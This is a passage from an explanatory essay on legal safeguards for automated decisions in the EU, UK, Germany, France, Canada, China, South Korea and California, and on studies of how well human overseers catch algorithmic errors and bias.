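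Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 on 7 September to fill this gap. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, the general framework that the inquiry recommended still did not exist. The bill would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions. It would also require human oversight of high-risk decisions, with the power to override the system, and create a right to a fast review. The Labor government has a majority in the lower house, so this private member's bill cannot pass without its support.

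Chaney's main evidence that the problem persists comes from care for older people. She says that for most of a year an algorithm made the final decision on their funding, and staff could not override it when it was wrong. After complaints, an ombudsman's investigation and pressure from the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only where a result was "clearly incorrect". Chaney is a politician arguing for her own bill, but by her account the government removed human discretion after an inquiry had spent months documenting what can happen without it.

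A right to review would not have been enough to stop Robodebt, because when people won at the tribunal, the department kept averaging everyone else's income. The inquiry therefore also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant rulings on benefits, and that senior officials have a system for noticing them. Letting outside experts see the rules might have stopped the scheme sooner. Whiteford recognised the flaw as soon as he suspected that the department was averaging income, but in 2017 he could not believe that it was.

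## When may a machine decide alone?

In the European Union, a machine may make a serious decision about someone on its own only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The United Kingdom dropped that rule for most decisions in February 2026 and now lets machines make them alone, provided people can have a human review the result. Germany lets agencies automate decisions that leave no discretion, and Canada lets federal departments automate those unlikely to do much harm. Most of these rules apply only when no person takes a real part in the decision, which gives organisations a reason to add an employee who approves whatever the computer proposes.

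### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, but the idea behind its Article 22 is older. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from judging someone's behaviour solely by automated processing.

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them seriously enough. To use it, a person first has to show that there was a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the leading judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), gives it a broad meaning. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court.)

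The decision must also rest "solely" on automated processing. The refusal of Leila's housing benefit meets this condition if the system decided alone, but not if a case worker really considered her claim.

Finally, the decision must have a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. Losing a benefit that the law grants is a legal effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. Small decisions that recur are harder to classify. One fare hardly changes an Uber driver's life, but the software that sets it determines everything he earns from the company. In a 2026 class action, the Dutch foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when this software sets the pay for each trip and chooses the driver.

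If all these conditions hold, the organisation needs one of three exceptions.

| Exception | Example | Minimum protection |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for a contract with the person | An online lender decides on a small loan within seconds | She can have a human intervene, give her side and contest the decision |
| EU or national law authorises it | A tax office assesses simple returns by computer | The law must contain suitable safeguards |
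| The person has explicitly consented | An applicant agrees that software may assess her | She can have a human intervene, give her side and contest the decision |

The CJEU held that the safeguards in a law authorising fully automated decisions must include at least the rights that Article 22 grants when a decision relies on a contract or consent. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, also require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

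Governments mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Dutch law, for instance, lets public bodies automate decisions they need to make for a legal duty or a public task, as long as the decisions are not based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. In its advice on Article 22, the Dutch data protection authority warned that profiling is a neutral term and that processing easily falls under it (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The GDPR's definition includes analysing a person's "economic situation". If comparing Leila's income with a ceiling counts as profiling, a Dutch agency would need a more specific law before a computer could refuse her.

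Article 22 would not have stopped a parliament from authorising a scheme like Robodebt, because it limits who or what may decide but not the rule they apply. But the CJEU added that an authorising law must respect the GDPR's general principles, including accuracy. An agency would struggle to show that a yearly average accurately records what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 is a ban or only a right that people have to claim. If it were only a right, a bank could let its software refuse applicants until somebody objected. The CJEU called it "a prohibition in principle" that nobody needs to invoke. This matters because many people would not know to object. The Dutch authority found in 2026 that nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million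 euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

### When the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. SCHUFA groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after a negative report from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information, and that lenders made the decisions.

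This argument would have left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score but said it had made no decision, while the lender had made a decision but would not normally know how SCHUFA had produced the score. The CJEU saw a risk that companies could get round Article 22 by dividing the work in this way. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's application when the score is too low.

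The CJEU gave no percentage for "strongly". A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores is easy to classify. The case is harder if the bank refuses 60% of them and lends to the other 40% after they show payslips to an employee, because both the score and the employee then matter a great deal. Courts will have to decide such cases one at a time.

The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Germany's statute on credit scoring could authorise the practice, and did not itself rule that SCHUFA had broken the law. The German court seriously doubted that the statute could, because it regulates how lenders use a score and not how an agency creates one.

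Other authorities have since acted against automated credit checks. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Austria's regulator found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. It also reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' sites.

The judgment applies less clearly to a model like the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. That model selected applications for an official to check, and a high score did not settle the outcome the way a low SCHUFA score usually settles a loan application. A parent would have to argue either that officials drew strongly on the score or that being selected for investigation is itself a significant effect.

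### The fine on Uber

On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, mainly for letting software suspend drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

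The case began when a human rights organisation took complaints from 171 French drivers to CNIL, the French regulator. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's software suspended drivers it had flagged for behavior such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Uber told Reuters that such suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

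Even if Uber proves that people made every permanent decision, it still has to defend the temporary ones. The question is how long someone must be unable to work before the effect is significant. A week without income would probably be enough, while ten minutes probably would not. The figure of 126 does not help much here, because it covers a single year and leaves out drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud. It is more relevant to the size of the fine than to whether Uber broke the law.

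Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about 1.78 billion euros in Uber's case. The authority imposed a little under half of that. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board reported in October 2026 that no court had made a final decision. Fines of this size are often reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under challenge. The decision shows how regulators interpret Article 22, but a court may still interpret it differently.

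### The United Kingdom's permission with safeguards

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 80* (2025) replaced that article with four new ones, which have applied since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines the decisions covered. A decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. To judge whether human involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

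Article 22B largely keeps the old ban, but only for decisions that use sensitive data. It usually doesn't cover decisions on ordinary loan or job applications.

Under Article 22C, an organisation that lets a machine make decisions about people must tell them about those decisions. It must also let them give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. Article 22D lets a government minister make further rules, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

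Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, calls the result "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*).

The change makes little difference to an online lender, which could often rely on the exception for contracts before and must give customers much the same rights now. It matters more to organisations that had no convenient exception. An employer sifting 2,000 job applications used to have to show that deciding by software alone was necessary, or get explicit consent from applicants who were hardly free to refuse. Now it can usually rely on its legitimate interest in filling the post, as long as it provides the safeguards.

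There is a reasonable case for this. Many automated decisions are quick, cheap and favourable, and few people who can get a loan within a minute want to wait for a clerk to approve it. Human time is better spent on the people who object. But an unfair refusal stands until somebody objects, and critics doubt that the safeguards are strong enough. Written evidence to the UK Parliament argued that the bill removed people's existing right and missed a chance to improve the safeguards. It also objected to letting a minister redefine the law's central concepts. A minister could use that power to make the law stricter, by setting a demanding standard for human involvement, or weaker, by letting the approval of a list of names count as involvement.

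The new articles do not apply to decisions made before February 2026. In March, the ICO published draft guidance on how to apply the articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and asked for comments.

### The EU's proposed rewrite

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would replace the right "not to be subject to" an automated decision with a list of conditions under which organisations may make one. The list keeps the three existing exceptions.

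The important change is to the exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. In guidelines from 2017, Europe's data protection authorities took the view that a decision does not qualify if a less intrusive method would work. An online lender that could afford to have employees assess applications would therefore have trouble relying on the exception. Under the proposal, the lender could rely on it even if a person could have made the decision.

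Supporters can point out that a strict regulator could make the exception meaningless under the current reading, because employees could assess almost any loan application if the lender hired enough of them. But under the proposal, it would no longer matter whether a human could decide. It is then hard to see which automated decisions on a contract would count as unnecessary, other than those that have little to do with the contract.

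PPC Land says that the Uber case "would have looked different" under the proposed text. That seems right for the suspensions, since Uber could have argued that it needed them to carry out its contracts with drivers. Uber would still have had to offer drivers human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. The finding that it told drivers too little rests on a different article.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the change the Commission proposes before it can become law. PPC Land still described it as a proposal in August 2026, and Rijo's explainer from October presents the existing text as current law.

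### Sorting by discretion in Germany and France

Under German administrative law, whether a machine may decide alone depends on whether the official would have had a choice, not on how much the decision affects someone. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an agency to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An agency has discretion if, for example, the law provides that it "may" reduce a fine. It has a margin of assessment if courts will largely defer to its judgement, as they do when examiners mark an oral exam.

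This distinction might not protect Leila. The term "monthly income" is vague, but German lawyers generally treat a vague term as having one correct meaning, which a court can determine. Interpreting it therefore does not legally count as discretion, even though the software team had to choose between two plausible readings. A computer could lawfully apply the team's choice to every claimant until a court rejected it.

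German rules on social benefits would help Leila more. They allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, but they require the agency to consider relevant facts that the person has stated and the automatic procedure would miss. If Leila wrote on the form that her March pay included 600 euros in back pay, the agency would be legally required to consider this even if its program had no field for it. The rule would not help her if she left this out because she did not know it mattered.

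France has since extended its 1978 law. A court still may not base a decision that assesses a person's behaviour on data processing designed to evaluate their personality. Administrative agencies may let an algorithm decide alone, but not with sensitive data, and they must tell the person they used one. The agency must also control the system well enough to explain in detail how it worked in that person's case. If the person appeals to the agency, an algorithm may not decide the appeal alone.

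The Constitutional Council, France's constitutional court, approved these rules in June 2018 but added that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. Matthias's responsibility gap depended on machines of this kind. An agency could still let a model decide alone if the agency had trained, tested and then frozen it, although the agency might find the model hard to explain.

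### Sorting by harm in Canada

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems by how much damage they could do. It covers systems used by federal departments, whether they assist an official or replace one. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels.

| Level | Likely effect on people | Who may make the final decision |
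|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person |

The questionnaire turns the answers into a percentage of the maximum possible risk. Up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, and up to 75% is Level III. The department also scores its precautions, such as consulting experts and testing for bias. If it earns at least 80% of the points available for these, it may deduct 15% from the risk score.

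Suppose a federal department planned to automate a benefit like Leila's, and the system scored 54% for risk. That would put it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If it scored high enough for precautions, a deduction would lower it to Level II, and it could refuse her claim without a person. The deduction gives departments a reason to take precautions, but it treats reducing the chance of a mistake as equivalent to reducing the harm a mistake does. Testing for bias makes a wrong refusal less likely, but it doesn't reduce the harm to someone who loses her home because of one.

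The department also assesses its own system, although it must publish the result. The Directive is an internal government policy, not a statute. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the public service, can hold departments to it, but the Directive does not give claimants a right to a human decision.

The German and Canadian approaches can lead to opposite results. Germany allows a large tax bill that follows from simple arithmetic to be fully automated, even if it would ruin the taxpayer, while Canada's approach could require human involvement because of the possible harm. Canada would probably let a system decide on a small discretionary grant to a sports club, but German law would not. The amount of discretion is a good guide to whether a machine can decide properly, and the possible harm is a good guide to how much a mistake would matter. Neither test is enough alone,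 since Leila's claim looked like arithmetic but the decision could leave her without a home.

### Rights to refuse in China and South Korea

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is narrower than the right to reject AI set out in the ethical norms of the same year. Organisations may use automated decisions, but must make them transparent and fair, and may not use them to charge people unreasonably different prices. If a decision has a major influence on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. The organisation must also assess the likely impact beforehand.

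South Korea added a similar rule to its Personal Information Protection Act, in force since March 2024. A person can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects her rights or duties, or ask for an explanation or a review. But she cannot refuse if the organisation relied on her consent, a contract or a law, though she may still ask for an explanation. The rule does not apply to automated decisions by administrative agencies. A separate law governs those and, like Germany's, bars full automation where the agency has discretion.

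In the EU, an organisation needs a lawful exception before it lets a machine decide alone. In China and South Korea, a machine can usually decide first, and the person affected has to find out about the decision and refuse it. China's right to refuse has fewer stated exceptions than South Korea's, but Article 24 does not specify what an organisation must do once someone refuses.

### California's rule on dismissal

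On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which requires human oversight when employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Kobie (2026), in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, explains that employers may keep using such systems with that oversight. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, cited monitoring software that had led employers to fire people by mistake. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill with the same nickname a year earlier.

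A rule that names the decisions it covers avoids the argument over what counts as a significant effect, because nobody has to prove that losing a job matters. But it can miss decisions that matter just as much. A rule that names only discipline and dismissal, for example, doesn't cover rejecting a job application, which can affect someone as much as a written warning. California's privacy regulator has partly filled this gap with separate rules on automated decisions, such as those on hiring, housing and lending, which start to apply to businesses in January 2027.

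### One loan refusal under three laws

Leila is now behind with her rent and applies online for a 3,000-euro loan. A credit agency's model gives her 38 points out of 100, and the bank's software refuses anyone below 50. No employee sees the application, and neither company uses sensitive data. Her rights depend on where she lives.

| | EU | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the software refuse her alone? | Only under an exception | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, if the process is transparent and fair |
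| What can she demand afterwards? | Human intervention, a chance to give her side and to contest the refusal | The same | An explanation, and not to be bound by a purely automated decision |
| What if she does nothing? | The refusal may still be unlawful | It stands, if the bank kept to its duties | It stands, if the bank kept to its duties |

In the EU, the bank would probably claim that automation was necessary for the contract. It could argue that nobody can assess thousands of small loans by hand within seconds, and a regulator might reply that customers could wait a day. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the credit agency has also made a decision about Leila, because the bank always follows its score. The agency has no contract with her, so it would have to rely on her prospective contract with the bank, on her consent or on a national law. If no exception applies, the refusal is unlawful whether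 or not she complains.

In Britain, the bank needs no exception, but it must tell her about the decision and have a person review it if she asks. That person could notice the back pay, or that she missed rent because she lost her benefit, and approve the loan. In China, she could reject the automated result, and the bank would presumably have an employee make a new decision.

None of the three laws entitles her to the money. An employee who follows the same lending policy may refuse her for the same reason, and the refusal will then be a human decision.

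EU countries were also due to apply new consumer credit rules from 20 November 2026. These rules let a borrower ask for human intervention and a review whenever automated processing played a part in assessing her, even if an employee made the final decision. Whether a decision was "solely" automated therefore matters less for most consumer loans.

### Employees who only press the button

The word "solely" is the weak point of Article 22. Suppose the bank hires a clerk to confirm its software's refusals. He has one minute for each and sees only the score. If his click counts as human involvement, the refusals are no longer solely automated, and Leila loses her rights under Article 22 to have someone intervene and to contest the result.

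Under the authorities' 2017 guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch authority went further in a March 2025 draft. According to PPC Land, it argued that reviewers must actually overrule the algorithm when this is warranted.

A Dutch court applied the idea in April 2023, in an earlier case about Uber. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Internal rules required them to look at other facts as well. The court was not persuaded in the case of three drivers, because Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result and nothing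 showed that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court treated the reviews as "only a symbolic act".

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him in person before closing his account. The cases differed mostly in what Uber could prove. Its employees may have studied all four files carefully, but Uber could show this for only one. A company can respond by reviewing cases properly or merely by keeping better records, and a court will not always be able to tell which it did.

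Under the SCHUFA judgment, a credit agency that produces a score is already making a decision if the bank nearly always follows that score, even when a bank employee is involved. This approach depends on how often people depart from the score rather than how they spend their time. A low rate of departure needs careful interpretation, since employees may agree with an accurate score for good reasons. The case also involved a separate credit agency, and courts may not apply the judgment in the same way to a bank or benefits office that produces its own scores.

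In Britain, the requirement for "meaningful" involvement is now in the statute, so the clerk's click should not count. Employers do not seem to have understood this. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment and found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Some employers may owe applicants the Article 22C safeguards without realising it, because they believe a person is making the decisions.

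Canada's Directive largely avoids the problem by also covering systems that assist officials, so a department cannot escape the impact assessment by having a person approve the system's output. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, but the protection again depends on what that person knows and can do.

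## Can a human overseer catch the machine's mistakes?

Human overseers catch some of a machine's mistakes, but in most studies they miss many and also overturn correct results. They do better when they have information about the case that the machine lacks, and the authority and time to act on it. Laws increasingly require those conditions, but they seldom require evidence that the overseers improve decisions.

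### What the rules ask of an overseer

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* sorts the 41 policies it surveys by how much they demand.

| Approach | Policies | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A person takes some part, or the people affected get safeguards | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Emphasising discretion | 14 | A person is free to depart from the system's output | Canada's Directive |
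| Requiring "meaningful" input | 7 | A person can disagree, understands the system and weighs all the relevant information | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

These numbers don't show which approach is most common worldwide. Ten of the 14 policies that emphasise discretion are manuals, court rulings and similar documents about American risk scores, which Green included because the scores were controversial. None of the seven policies in the last row defines "meaningful", so Green inferred the term's three parts from what the policies have in common.

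The EU's AI Act sets more specific oversight rules for "high-risk" systems, including AI that assesses people for public benefits or credit. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that the overseer can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop them. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities may skip this second check where the law considers it disproportionate.

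Deployers must also choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them, a requirement reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. An agency that gave Leila's case worker ninety seconds per claim would have trouble arguing that it had supported the worker.

Article 14 also addresses automation bias, but only by requiring that the overseer be able "to remain aware" of it, and people can be aware of a bias and still have it. The requirement is still an advance on earlier EU policy. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, examined three EU policy documents on AI and argued that they did not reflect decades of research on how badly people supervise machines.

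These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published a law postponing them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. By October only one had appeared, on quality management, so developers still have no official standard for effective oversight. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. A program that compares Leila's income with a ceiling would probably fall outside Article 14, while a model trained on past claims would not.

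American federal agencies already have to follow rules on AI. The April 2025 instructions from OMB, the White House budget office, treat AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. This holds whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by having someone approve the output. If a high-impact system doesn't meet the minimum practices, which include human oversight, the agency must stop using it. Small, short pilot programmes are exempt.

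But "principal basis" is open to argument. In August 2026 the government's personnel agency advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A manager who chooses among the ten applicants that software ranked highest may feel that she made the decision, although the software eliminated everyone else. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the chief AI officer at the Department of Homeland Security may now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, even its bans on particular uses.

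### Must an official ask whether the system works?

Britain's new safeguards for automated decisions do not apply once an official is meaningfully involved, even if a system's recommendation largely determined the result. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older rule of English law can fill this gap.

The rule comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, rather than replace them as its predecessor had planned. The education secretary doubted that the council could select the pupils in time, especially since teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to follow the old plan. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock reasoned that a minister must ask himself the right question and take reasonable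 steps to get the information he needs to answer it. The education secretary had never found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation must likewise inquire into the system as well as the case. The official needs some reason to believe that the system suits this kind of decision and is reliable enough. If Leila lived in England, her lawyer could ask what the agency knew about the system wrongly refusing people with irregular pay. How much an authority must find out would depend on the law it is applying and how heavily it relies on the system.

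The obstacle is that courts leave authorities a lot of freedom to decide how much to investigate. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, judges said they would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this test is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it is, because the more an authority relies on a score, the more irrational it becomes to know nothing about the score's accuracy. Huq seems right about an agency that has never measured its errors. But an agency that has read the supplier's test results for a different benefit in another country might well satisfy a court. Craig's doubt looks justified in that case.

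Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, reaches a similar view in *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025) from a different principle, that officials may not hand over a decision that Parliament gave to them. Courts have applied this principle to a home secretary who rubber-stamped other people's advice. Sales suggests that using a system could be lawful if the official can show that she had the authority and competence to change the result and considered all the relevant data. He also says judges should examine whether she took into account the system's accuracy in live use and the factors it leaves out.

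Both lawyers are arguing about what courts should do. Their approach would be hard on case workers if it required each of them to investigate the software, since Leila's case worker cannot measure its error rate herself. The agency can, so the legal duty makes most sense if it falls on the agency.

### Following the machine when it is wrong

The classic experiments on automation bias come from aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft with instruments that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended what to do. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it missed the event about 40% of the time, while those without it rarely did. Students also followed recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

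Student volunteers in a simulator are very different from benefit officials, but police have made the same kind of mistake in the field. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged the computer's matches correct at three times the true rate, even though nobody had told them they must follow the system.

In the experiments Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions, although he found several policies that recommend them. Explanations could increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and in one study this happened even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another, showing people a model's internal workings made them worse at noticing its errors.

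However, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than advice from a human expert. The first two experiments involved 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants. Participants received advice in a scenario about teachers' contracts. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Other information in the file gave them reason to doubt the advice.

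The result suggests that officials don't defer more to advice from a computer than to advice from a person, but they may still defer too much to both.

### Overseers and discrimination

The second Dutch experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it agrees with a stereotype and ignore it when it doesn't. Participants were more likely to follow negative advice about a teacher when the teacher was from an ethnic minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. An overseer who does this lets a system's biased advice through and corrects its errors mainly for people she already favours.

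The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested them soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, greater awareness of discrimination can change how people oversee a system, although the experiment can't show how long the effect lasted.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Those given a system that discriminated by gender were as likely to follow it as those given one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less biased choices, although the participants'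 own prejudices still had some effect.

Reviewers may miss bias because they see one file at a time. A biased recommendation to reject one woman can look sensible, and the bias becomes visible only when somebody compares hundreds of men and women. In interviews after the experiment, participants also said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. Correcting the model and checking its overall results would probably do more to reduce bias than telling overseers to be careful.

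### Judges with risk scores

American courts offer the largest natural test, because many judges see a score predicting whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. Judges are normally free to ignore the score. According to the studies Green reviews, they frequently detained people despite recommendations to release them. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

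Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether such overrides improved bail decisions. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court, so the researchers compared stricter and more lenient judges, who see similar defendants because courts assign cases more or less at random. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

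Judges have little chance to learn which group they belong to, because someone they wrongly detain cannot prove it. Leila's case worker has the same problem. If she approves a wrong refusal and the claimant gives up, she never hears about the mistake.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results more favorable to the judge. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the court saw a risk score. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael and colleagues report that seeing the score did not make decisions on cash bail significantly more accurate. But following the score alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge, as would following an early language model. Whether human discretion helps therefore depends a good deal on the particular judge and score, though a trial in one county can't show how common either result is.

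### The screeners who noticed

The best evidence for human oversight comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on a child-welfare hotline there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A screening tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a glitch made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. The glitch tested their oversight in a way that an agency could not ethically have done on purpose.

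De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been. They found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers did not know about the glitch, but they had heard what the caller alleged and could look up the family's records, which gave them their own reasons to doubt a score.

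A later study of the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022), suggests that this discretion also made the system fairer. If workers had always followed the tool, the share of reports they investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. They did not always follow it, and their decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. A smaller gap does not by itself prove that the individual decisions were better, and the first study does not show that workers caught every error.

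Unlike the people in many of the less successful experiments, these workers had experience, information of their own, and a job that required them to form a view of the family. Leila's case worker would be in a similar position if she could see the payslips and phone the employer. With only a score and ninety seconds, she is more like the students in the simulator. The Michigan fraud cases are consistent with this, since the investigators had to apply the computer's own rules.

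### Overseeing a language model

Training is a common answer to these problems. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi and colleagues, reports a small trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those who received only sound suggestions.

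Even after training, the doctors in the trial did not filter out all the bad advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that doctors would do better alone. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones would make fewer mistakes in cases like these. But overseeing them is not necessarily easier, because people have less reason to stay alert when errors are rare.

People can also adopt a system's bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job applicants. Without AI, or with a neutral system, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured applicants of one race, they chose those applicants up to 90% of the time. The participants were not real recruiters and their choices had no consequences, so the figure may be higher than it would be in real hiring, but the change from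 equal rates was very large.

Language models make oversight harder in a way these experiments did not test. An agency may use one to summarise the file as well as recommend a result. If the summary of Leila's claim leaves out the payslip that shows the back pay, the case worker checks the refusal against evidence that the same system selected. The case worker could then reasonably agree with the refusal even though it is wrong. To catch the mistake, she would need access to the original documents and enough time to read them.

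### When a reviewer makes things worse

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000. She corrects 30% of the wrong ones, which is 15, but also mistakenly reverses 2% of the 950 correct ones, which is 19. The number of correct decisions falls from 950 to 946.

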